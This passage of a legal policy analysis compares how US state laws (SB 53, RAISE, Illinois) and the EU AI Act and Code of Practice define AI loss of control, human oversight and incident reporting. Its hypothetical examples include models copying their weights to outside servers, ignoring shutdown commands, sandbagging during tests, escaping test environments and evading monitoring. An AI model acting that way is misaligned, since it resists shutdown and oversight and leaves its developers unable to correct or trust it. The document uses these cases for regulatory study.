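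Soon after Newsom signed the act, Singer and Phillips-Robins called the final threshold "a high bar", much higher than in the earlier drafts. They accepted that it would reduce the burden on companies, but warned that governments might be less able to deal with future harms if companies shared less information. I find this warning persuasive, partly because the act's findings describe incident reporting as a way to inform officials of "ongoing and emerging risks", but three of the four triggers leave out emerging risks that have not yet hurt anyone.

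SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This requirement does not cover "critical safety incident" or "catastrophic risk", so the legislature would have to take up any change to those definitions on its own initiative.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had settled the wording of SB 53. The original bill largely followed SB 1047, and treated a model's autonomous behaviour or a failure of its controls as an incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December on condition that the legislature amend it. According to *The New Frontier*, a comparison by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, the amendment brought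 New York "neatly into alignment with California". The amended act takes its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident from SB 53 (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026), which in effect raised New York's reporting threshold to match California's.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, the official version of SB 315, started from the California text and has the same four triggers in nearly the same words, including an undefined "loss of control". Dunne (2026), writing for George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, thinks the three laws look like an intentionally coordinated set. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI supports this approach, which it calls "reverse federalism", because matching state laws could serve as a national standard.

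The differences are mainly in timing and enforcement:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Time to report | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from reason to believe an incident occurred | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
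| Independent audits | No | No | Yes, for large frontier developers |

California's starting date comes from KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*, and the Illinois penalties come from Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat With Tough New Safety Law* (2026), a news report that cites the bill. Illinois developers must report incidents to both the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to McDermott's law firm summary, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Illinois is also the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits check a company's safety practices and don't search for incidents, but an auditor might come across events that the company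 had decided not to report.

The reporting periods in Illinois and California differ in when they start as well as in length. Illinois's 72 hours start once a company has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. California's 15 days start when the company discovers the incident, which it could take to mean the day its investigation ends. If a frontier model's failure injures a hospital patient on Monday, and by Tuesday the developer has good reason to suspect a loss of control, it would have to report by Friday in Illinois. In California, it could spend three weeks confirming the cause and then argue that it still had 15 days left.

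A shorter reporting deadline makes no difference if an event does not meet the definition. The theft of a model that has not yet hurt anyone, or the escape of an agent that damages only data, usually does not have to be reported in any of the three states. All three also use the phrase "loss of control" without defining it, so their officials could interpret it differently.

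## What does the EU's human-oversight duty require?

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's human-oversight rule, regulates how companies design high-risk AI systems, not what happens when control fails. It does not use the phrase "loss of control".

### Which systems are high-risk

The AI Act classifies systems mainly by their intended purpose, regardless of how much computation was used to train them. The European Commission's *Article 6* page lists two ways a system can be high-risk. The first covers AI that is itself a product, or a safety component of one, if EU product-safety law requires an independent assessment before sale, as it does for many medical devices. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, credit scoring, education, policing and critical infrastructure.

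An Annex III system does not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. This exception never applies to a system that profiles people. The European Commission's *Employment* page classifies a tool that ranks job applicants as high-risk, but not one that only schedules interviews. Providers assess their own systems and must document any decision that an Annex III system is not high-risk.

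Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a company cannot avoid the high-risk rules by having a person approve every decision, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a summary for businesses. The guidelines also treat several linked AI agents as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about someone, so a company could not avoid the rules by dividing the work among them.

Article 14 does not cover many of the systems that raise concerns about loss of control. A general-purpose model is not high-risk merely because it is very capable, and separate rules cover such models. The amended Act (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) also excludes military systems and most research, testing and development before a system reaches the market. Article 14 therefore probably does not apply if an agent escapes from its developer's test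 environment before release.

### What the provider and the deployer must do

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system and puts its name on it, and the deployer, which uses it. If a software company sells a CV-ranking tool to a supermarket chain, the company is the provider and the chain is the deployer.

Article 14 applies mainly to the provider. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as accuracy and data quality. The provider must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. The Act's definition of foreseeable misuse includes interaction with other AI systems, so the maker of a CV-ranking tool should probably expect applicants to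 use chatbots to write CVs that score well.

Oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it. The provider can build measures into the product, where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The software company could therefore build an override function into its tool and leave the supermarket to have a second recruiter review rejected applications. How well the second measure works would depend largely on the supermarket.

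According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep the system's automatic logs under its control for at least six months. But the Act lets the deployer organise its own resources and does not, for example, limit how many applications a recruiter may review in an hour.

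Article 26 also comes closer than Article 14 to regulating what happens when something goes wrong. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk as defined in the Act, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. Serious incidents have a separate reporting rule. The duty to suspend use depends on risk, so it could apply to a system that people fully control but that treats applicants unfairly.

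### The five abilities

Article 14 lists five things that the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Suppose the supermarket chain receives 600 applications for 20 jobs. The tool gives each applicant a score out of 100, and a recruiter uses the scores to decide whom to interview. There is no official checklist for this case, so the judgments below are only the more likely readings.

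**Understanding the system.** The recruiter must be able to understand the tool's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies. The provider would help her do this by disclosing that scores were less reliable for people with foreign qualifications, and by having the tool alert her if it suddenly began rejecting far more women than usual. A brochure claiming 95 per cent accuracy, without explaining what the tool was accurate at, would probably not be enough.

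Article 14 requires only that the recruiter be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, not that she resist it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarises this bias as "overtrust in AI outputs". A tool that asked for her own opinion before showing its score would remind her of it regularly. A single warning on page 80 of the manual would be much less likely to keep her aware, although the provider could argue that it had told her.

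**Interpreting the output.** If an applicant scores 62, the recruiter needs to know whether this is a ranking, a prediction of job performance or a measure of how closely the CV matches the advertisement. The tool should also show which parts of the application affected the score most. An unexplained score would probably not meet the duty, nor would a plausible explanation that did not reflect how the tool had reached it.

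**Overriding the output.** The recruiter must be able to ignore the tool or reverse its output in any particular case. She can do this if the tool lets her move a low-scoring applicant onto the interview list and cancel a rejection before it goes out, but not if it automatically emails rejections at midnight and deletes the applications. Even a well-designed override may be useless if her manager questions every use of it, but in that case the deployer has failed to give her enough authority.

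The recruiter must be able to intervene in the hiring tool's operation or interrupt it, through a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". This could mean holding the remaining applications for someone to read. A stop button that rejected every applicant the tool had not yet scored would not leave it in a safe state.

A safe state is much harder to design for a system that has to run continuously. The electricity company that has relied on AI for ten years could black out a region by pressing a working stop button. The AI's provider would need to supply a fallback, such as a simpler automatic controller. Article 14 could therefore prevent some of the passive losses of control described in the International AI Safety Reports. However, it doesn't explicitly require a company to keep enough staff who can do the job without AI.

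### The two-person check

Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance by features such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. For example, if a stadium's system matched a spectator to a list of banned fans, one guard could not eject him based on the match alone, assuming the law allowed the stadium to use the system at all.

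The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a face scan to unlock an office door, according to the text of the Act's annex in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 3 High-Risk AI Systems Referred to in Article 6(2)*. EU or national law can also lift the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the check disproportionate. A false match can be especially harmful in these areas because it could lead to an arrest.

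Only the two-person check in Article 14 makes an action depend on people having exercised oversight; the rest of the article requires that they be able to exercise it.

### Is a breach a loss of control?

A breach of Article 14 is not in itself a loss of control as the state laws or the International AI Safety Reports use the term. A provider that sells a hiring tool without an override function is in breach even if the tool never makes a mistake. People can also lose control of a system that complies with Article 14, for instance if an attacker disables a well-designed stop function in a way nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Applying the five questions to Article 14 shows why a breach differs from a loss of control.

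Article 14 concerns control by the people whom the deployer assigns to oversee the system. It does not require the provider to be able to stop a system after selling it. A hospital's AI system could comply even if its maker had no remote access to it, as long as hospital staff could understand, override and stop it. SB 53's deception trigger, by contrast, concerns only the developer's controls.

Article 14 requires that people be able to control a system, and Article 26 adds some duties to exercise that control. Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring system with excellent controls, then gives one loan officer 400 decisions a day to check. The provider may have fully complied with Article 14, but the bank could still be in breach of Article 26, because an officer with about a minute per file arguably lacks the "necessary support". The same problem would arise if a company left a high-risk system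 of AI agents running overnight with a stop button but nobody watching.

A provider breaches Article 14 through how it designs and supplies a system, so a breach can exist even if no incident occurs and no harm results. The likely harm does determine how much oversight the system needs. The article doesn't specify how long a lapse in oversight must last. People must be able to oversee the system whenever it is in use, so a stop button that worked only during office hours would be inadequate for a system that ran all night.

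Control in this sense can be partial. The recruiter may be able to override every score and stop the tool whenever she likes, but have no idea what the scores mean, so she would have no good way to choose which decisions to undo. Each ability also comes in degrees, since she might have an hour to cancel a rejection, or a week. It would be odd to say she had lost control of the tool, because she never had full control of it.

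The proportionality test also makes the required amount of control vary. A system that suggests which exam papers a teacher should mark again may need less oversight than one that helps to run a power station. This is more flexible than the loss-of-control trigger in SB 53, which either applies to an event or doesn't. But providers are less certain how much oversight is enough, and a regulator may find it hard to prove that a provider has fallen short.

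### Do human overseers catch errors?

Article 14 reduces harm only if the people overseeing a system notice its errors and act on them. Research on automation bias in older automated systems gives some reason to doubt that they will. The Commission's employment examples also describe cases in which people are formally in charge but have little influence. In one, a system flags some job applicants as high-risk after background checks, and recruiters may drop them before a caseworker has opened their files. In another, people officially oversee drivers' pay at a ride-hailing company, but an algorithm sets the pay and appeals rarely change it.

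The Commission wrote these examples to explain which systems are high-risk. They are plausible, but they don't measure how often overseers miss errors, and a company's own figures may not either. Suppose a recruiter reviews 1,000 applications, 50 of which the tool has scored wrongly. She overrides the tool 30 times, but only 10 of those overrides involve one of the 50 errors. The company could truthfully report 30 overrides, which sounds like active oversight, even though she caught only 20 per cent of the errors and made 20 changes where the tool had been right.

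A better test would plant known errors among ordinary cases and count how many the recruiter caught. It should also compare her decisions with those of recruiters working without the tool, because someone who would have made the same mistake alone has not necessarily relied too much on the tool. The result would apply only to similar working conditions, since a recruiter who catches most errors with ten minutes for each application might catch very few with thirty seconds.

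In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. They also think the Act divides responsibility for reducing the bias unevenly, and they expect the awareness requirement to be hard to enforce. The text supports them on the division of responsibility. Article 14 mentions automation bias, but Article 26, on deployers' duties, does not, although the deployer decides how much time and training an overseer gets. The awareness requirement also seems hard to enforce, because an inspector can check whether a warning appeared on the screen but can't easily tell whether anybody took it seriously.

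The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 package of amendments to the Act, may have slightly weakened human oversight. Companies previously had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. They now have to take measures to support its development, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Deployers of high-risk systems still have to choose competent overseers, but the general literacy duty behind that requirement is weaker.

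One reply is that poor oversight calls for better design and does not show that human oversight is useless. A hiring tool could ask the recruiter for her own judgment before revealing its score, or direct her attention to the cases where its score was least certain. The supermarket could limit how many applications she handled and occasionally plant errors to keep her alert. Article 14 gives this approach some support because it requires that people can oversee the system "effectively" and mentions appropriate interface tools.

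Such measures would still need testing. Directing attention to uncertain cases does not help with errors the tool makes confidently, and a detailed explanation might make a wrong score more persuasive. The measures also cost money. Hiring tools appeal to companies largely because they let one recruiter process far more applications, and careful review would reduce that saving. The reply is therefore strongest for rare, important decisions, where a company can afford careful review of each one.

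### When the duty applies

Article 14 does not yet bind companies. Its requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)*. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed both dates. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including hiring and credit tools, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

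These dates are fixed, and companies should not expect another extension if technical standards are late, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are covered only if their design later changes significantly, though a separate provision applies to systems meant for public authorities. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay in use for years without meeting Article 14, so providers have a reason to release products before the deadline.

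The Omnibus also narrowed the duty for some products. It moved machinery into a group to which Article 14 does not apply directly and for which the EU must make separate rules, so many industrial robots may be outside the article. For other regulated products, the Commission can limit the oversight requirements where existing product law gives equivalent protection.

Technical standards will probably determine much of what Article 14 means in practice. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has officially recognised, the law presumes that it meets the corresponding requirement. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The only harmonised standard published by then concerned quality management, meaning a provider's internal processes for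 ensuring compliance. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), that standard creates a presumption of conformity with Article 17, not Article 14.

The German standards body, DIN, invited comments on a draft standard for human oversight until 7 October 2026 (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The draft contains requirements and guidance for organisations that put AI systems on the market, and is not specific to any sector, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. It therefore seems unlikely to settle how long a recruiter should spend on each application, or what a safe state is for a power grid.

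The European Commission also missed Article 6's deadline of 2 February 2026 for publishing guidelines on classifying high-risk systems. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) did not appear until May. *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission intended to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* points out that the guidelines are not binding and do not explain how to comply with Article 14.

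The Future of Privacy Forum think tank's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists further guidelines due on risk management, quality management and how the Act's requirements apply to high-risk systems, but no separate guidelines on Article 14. Certain deployers must assess effects on fundamental rights before using an Annex III system, and a template for that assessment may give them some help. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is accepting comments on a draft until 15 January 2027.

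## How does the EU treat loss of control in general-purpose models?

The AI Act regulates the most capable general-purpose models according to what they can do rather than their intended use. Their developers must look for large-scale risks and reduce them, and a voluntary code of practice names loss of control as one of those risks. The duty to report incidents depends mainly on harm, such as a death, rather than on whether the developer lost control of the model. A developer could therefore lose control of a model without having to report it.

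### Which models the rules cover

The strictest rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to models with "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable damage to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale, for example from one model to the many products other companies build on it. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, unlike SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

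To make the definition easier to apply, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law. The Commission can amend the criteria as technology develops, and a company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting them, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*.

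*Article 55*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires developers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Developers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks arising from a model's development, release or use, and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

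Article 55 doesn't list systemic risks. The Act's closest reference to loss of control is in a recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's aims but create no duties of their own. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which roughly means models pursuing something other than what people wanted. The recital also links systemic risk to a model's autonomy and access to tools. It doesn't explain when an "issue of control" becomes serious enough to matter, so the Act gives companies little guidance.

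### The Code's definition

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify ..." in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Thirteen independent experts prepared the Code with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

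Because the definition uses the word "or", losing any one of the three abilities is enough. It would therefore include a model that people could always switch off but could no longer retrain. The word "reliably" widens the definition further. If a model ignored one shutdown command in twenty, its developer could still shut it down by trying again, but not reliably. The Code doesn't set a maximum failure rate, and a rate that is acceptable for a chatbot might be far too high for an agent with access to a power station.

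The 2025 International AI Safety Report counts a situation as loss of control only if there is no clear path to regaining control. The Code has no such condition, probably because it covers what companies should investigate before a release, when even a temporary failure of control would be useful evidence, whereas the report described an outcome that governments might face.

According to the Code, the risk may emerge from misalignment with human intent or values, self-reasoning (a model's ability to reason about itself, including whether someone is testing it), self-replication, self-improvement, deception, resistance to changes in its goals, power-seeking, and creating or improving other AI systems autonomously. A longer appendix covers the sources of all systemic risks, and many of its entries are relevant to loss of control.

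| Type of source | Examples relevant to loss of control |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Evading human oversight, operating autonomously, planning over long periods, automating AI research |
| Propensities | Resisting changes to its goals, "colluding" with other AI systems, acting without reasonable regard for the law |
| Affordances and context | Access to tools and computing power, a low level of human oversight, poor infrastructure security |

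These groups closely match the 2026 International AI Safety Report's three conditions for an active loss of control. The sources that the definition names are mostly ways a model might work against its developer, so they fit active loss of control best. The Code doesn't exclude passive loss, since its lists are not exhaustive and the longer one includes the level of human oversight. But passive loss fits the definition awkwardly, because the electricity company that can no longer run its grid by hand could still shut the model down, though this would cause a blackout.

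### What a company that signs must do

Companies that sign the Code, called signatories, must follow a set process before they release a model. As part of it, they must assess four risks: loss of control; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must assess loss of control even if they find the idea far-fetched. Signatories decide for themselves whether their models pose any other risks.

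The developer then has to write scenarios in which people might lose control. For example, the agent could find a password in the company's files, copy its own weights to a rented server and keep running there after engineers shut down the original. The developer would need to work out which steps the model could take, whether it would tend to take them, and which safeguards would stop it. Other evidence could come from research papers, past incidents, forecasts and interviews with experts.

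A model may behave differently when it detects a test. The Code requires developers to minimise this risk, and mentions "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Testers must have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, a version with the fewest safeguards, because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests might otherwise appear unable to carry them out. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the developer has searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty.

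Next, the developer estimates how probable and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a description, such as an unlikely event with a high impact. Allowing descriptions makes sense for loss of control because there are no accident statistics from which to calculate a probability. But it also lets a developer choose a reassuring description, and two companies with the same test results could reach different estimates.

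The developer must decide whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it has set for itself and adding a safety margin. If the risk is acceptable, the developer may proceed. Otherwise, it has to hold the model back or restrict it, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. Safeguards could include releasing the model only to vetted users at first, monitoring its outputs, or isolating it from the rest of the company's network to make self-copying harder. The Code treats models as potential insider threats, along with disgruntled staff and industrial spies, so the developer also has to protect the model's weights from the model itself.

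These steps apply to developing and using a model as well as selling it. A developer that found the risk unacceptable halfway through training would have to deal with it before continuing. The wide definition of loss of control can therefore delay a product as well as add to the developer's reporting.

The developer sends the AI Office a Model Report, which must explain why the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that would no longer be true. The report is due by the time the developer releases the model, or up to 15 business days later if the developer provides an interim report and the Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The Code doesn't require the AI Office to approve the model before release, so the developer makes the decision, though officials can examine it.

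### When a company must report an incident

Under this process, a developer's duty to notify the authorities depends on whether an event is a "serious incident" under Article 3(49) of the Act, not on whether it fits the Code's definition of loss of control. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

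A serious incident can occur without any loss of control. If a model recommended the wrong dose of a medicine and a patient died, the developer would probably have to report the death, even if the model had followed every instruction and engineers could correct it within minutes. But a model that repeatedly ignored shutdown commands would not cause a serious incident if this did no damage.

The Code gives signatories a different deadline for each type of consequence.

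| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the exfiltration (unauthorised access or copying-out) of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

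The deadlines start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The company therefore can't wait until its investigation ends, which California's wording might allow. Starting the deadlines at awareness also partly answers an objection that industry groups made to SB 53, that a developer may not know what happens after another company modifies its model. However, the Code requires the developer to look for incidents in sources such as media reports, police reports and social media.

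The initial report covers what happened, the harm, the model's role and the company's response. Signatories then update it at least every four weeks and send a final report, with a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident. They also have to collect relevant information before an incident occurs, because the records that would explain it may be lost or overwritten before anyone notices it.

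The Act covers a broader range of harms than the US state laws do. An escaped agent that destroyed another company's equipment might cause "serious harm to property" even if the damage were well below SB 53's $1 billion threshold and no one were injured. But the Act doesn't define how much harm is serious. The Commission's draft guidance, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) dates to 26 September 2025, doesn't cover incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk.

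The draft still shows how the Commission reads the same definition for high-risk systems. According to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, disruption is "irreversible" if people cannot reliably restore the service without long lead times. Examples include having to rebuild physical infrastructure and losing essential records such as patient data. A company that is still unsure after two days should send an initial report. This meaning of "irreversible" is closer to the "extremely costly" test in the 2026 International AI Safety Report than to the word's ordinary meaning. If the Commission read it the same way for general-purpose models, an agent that permanently erased a region's medical records could trigger the two-day deadline. The draft covers violations of fundamental rights only if they are serious and affect many people.

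### Is it reportable if a model copies itself out?

The Code's five-day reporting deadline expressly covers "(self-)exfiltration" of weights, in which the model itself or an unauthorised person accesses the weights in secure storage or transfers them elsewhere. However, the Act's list of harms does not include cybersecurity breaches, so it is unclear whether a developer must report a model that copied its weights to an outside server if engineers deleted the copy before it did any damage.

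The Code's wording provides a fairly strong case for reporting a model's self-exfiltration even when it causes no death, damage or disruption. Exfiltration has its own deadline, separate from the deadlines for those harms, and the entry would add little if one of them also had to occur. The Code also states that it should be interpreted in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a model that has successfully exfiltrated itself is a very clear warning of loss of control.

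The argument that a breach is reportable only if it causes a harm listed in the Act relies on the Code's legal status. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation, and the Act requires one of the listed harms for a serious incident. A memo by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, quotes a description of the Code as guidance that helps companies meet their duties "without creating new ones". On this reading, the five-day deadline applies only to breaches that already qualify as serious incidents.

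A developer might try to settle the question by treating the exfiltration as serious harm to property, because the weights of a leading model are extremely valuable. This argument is stronger if thieves have taken the weights than if the model made a copy that engineers deleted an hour later. A cautious signatory would probably report both cases, especially as the Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. But the AI Office could struggle to show that a company had broken the Act by not reporting a harmless copy.

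The AI Office might learn of the event even if no incident report is due. The Code defines a "near miss" as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. If a near miss gives a developer reasonable grounds to think that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds, it has to update its Model Report and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. The developer only has to finish the update within a "reasonable" time, so officials might hear much later than under the five-day rule. Near misses involving similar models count too, so a developer could have to reconsider its own model after a competitor's agent escapes.

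### The five questions

The Code refers to "humans" losing control without specifying which humans. It is therefore unclear whether the theft of a model counts as a loss of control, since the developer cannot direct the stolen copy but the thieves can. A similar problem arises when a company publishes a model's weights, since it cannot afterwards shut down every copy. The Code deals with theft mainly through security measures, so signatories have to address it under either reading.

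The EU's definition of loss of control concerns whether people can control a model, not whether they are doing so at a given moment. A company that leaves its agents running overnight has kept control if its stop button works reliably, but it would still have to consider the lack of supervision as a possible source of risk.

Companies following the Code should assess the possibility of losing control in future, so no particular event has to occur first. An agent's failed attempt to disable its monitoring is therefore relevant evidence, whether or not the attempt itself counts as a loss of control.

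The Code also sets no minimum duration for a loss of control. Difficulty of reversal is one of six characteristics that can contribute to a systemic risk, but it is not essential. This supports Stix and colleagues' reading that the Code doesn't necessarily require the loss to be irreversible.

The likelihood of harm affects what a developer must do, even though harm is not part of the definition of loss of control. The Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and the Code relies on that definition when its own list is unclear. A developer could therefore reasonably give little weight to the possibility of a harmless program that nobody could delete.

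The definition of a serious incident gives almost the opposite answers. It does not matter who controls the system, or for how long, but harm must have occurred. The difference is clearest in particular cases:

| Event | Loss of control as the Code defines it | Serious incident under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| A model gives a fatal medical recommendation, and engineers correct it at once | No | Probably |
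| A model ignores a tenth of shutdown commands, with no damage | Probably | No |
| An agent resists shutdown and destroys a factory's equipment | Yes | Probably |
| A model copies its weights to an outside server, and engineers delete the copy within an hour | Possibly, for that hour | Disputed |

Assessing an ability lets a company test for failures before anyone is harmed, but the result depends on the quality of the tests and on what the company considers reliable. The EU uses this test only for assessing risks and uses harm as the test for reporting. This avoids some of the difficulty with SB 53, whose loss-of-control trigger requires proof of both loss of control and harm. But a developer's strongest evidence of danger, a failure of control that did no harm, may reach the AI Office only in an updated Model Report.

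### Who signed, and who enforces the rules

Signing the code is voluntary. In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. Many signatories do not make models advanced enough for the safety and security chapter to apply. xAI signed only that chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

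A company that doesn't sign the Code of Practice must still comply with Article 55. If it also doesn't follow an official European standard, it must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", according to *Article 55*, an annotated online copy of the provision. It could define loss of control differently from the Code if it persuaded the Commission that it had properly assessed and reduced the risk. For signatories, the Commission will focus on whether they follow the Code, according to its *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025).

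Following the Code does not guarantee compliance with the Act. The recitals to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, describe such codes as having "limited legal effect" and confirm that they create no presumption of conformity. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through an implementing act. It left the Act's definitions of systemic risk and serious incident unchanged, so the mismatch over exfiltration remains.

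The duties in Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It has exclusive authority over general-purpose models, so companies do not have to deal with 27 national regulators that interpret loss of control differently. Enforcement starts in August 2027 for models that were already on the market when the duties began, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) by IDPC, Malta's data protection authority.

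It is less clear how far these powers extend to unreleased models. The Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. Yet Article 55 covers risks that stem from development, and the Code calls for signatories to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. The Act also exempts models that a company uses purely for its own internal processes, but not models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). A developer that used an unreleased model in its EU offices might therefore have to comply. If the model escaped while it was only being tested, the developer could argue that the Act did not yet apply.

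## Who decides what the words mean when the law leaves them open?

The three state laws leave "loss of control" undefined, and the EU's Code of Practice defines it without measurable limits. AI companies supply much of the missing detail in their own safety documents, and in California a large developer can be penalized for not following its own document.

### How a company's wording gains legal force

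Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must follow the frontier AI framework it publishes. The act lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, including how the developer identifies critical safety incidents and what thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer chooses the thresholds. One company might treat a model as dangerous once it can copy itself to another server, while a second company might do so only once the model can keep running there for a month.

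A developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the copy of the act in AGORA. If a company promises to test every new model for the ability to disable its monitoring, then releases one without running the test, it has broken the law even if the model is harmless. A competitor that never made the promise could skip the same test without penalty.

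The company can also change its framework, which it must review at least once a year. It must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Nobody outside the company has to approve the change, even if it weakens the framework.

A company's definition does not change the meaning of the act. If a framework reserved "loss of control" for permanent escapes, and an agent that escaped for an hour injured someone, a court would still ask what the legislature meant by the phrase. But the company's terms can affect which events it reports. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), the company sorts possible incidents under a separate response plan, using definitions "optimized for operational decision-making", and then checks whether any law requires a report.

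### Risk tiers under the EU Code

Companies that sign the EU's Code start from its definition of loss of control. Each company then writes its own criteria for accepting a risk and its own risk tiers, which are levels of danger it sets in advance and compares its models with. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes the Code's conditions for these tiers. A company must define them by what models can do, make them measurable, and include at least one that its model has not yet reached.

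These conditions leave signatories a lot of room. One could set its top tier at a model that evades monitoring in half of its attempts, and another at a model that does so once in a hundred attempts. Both tiers are measurable, but the same model could reach the top tier at one company and not at the other. The AI Office can at least question a tier that nobody could measure, whereas California's SB 53 doesn't require a company's thresholds to be measurable.

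### How the companies word it

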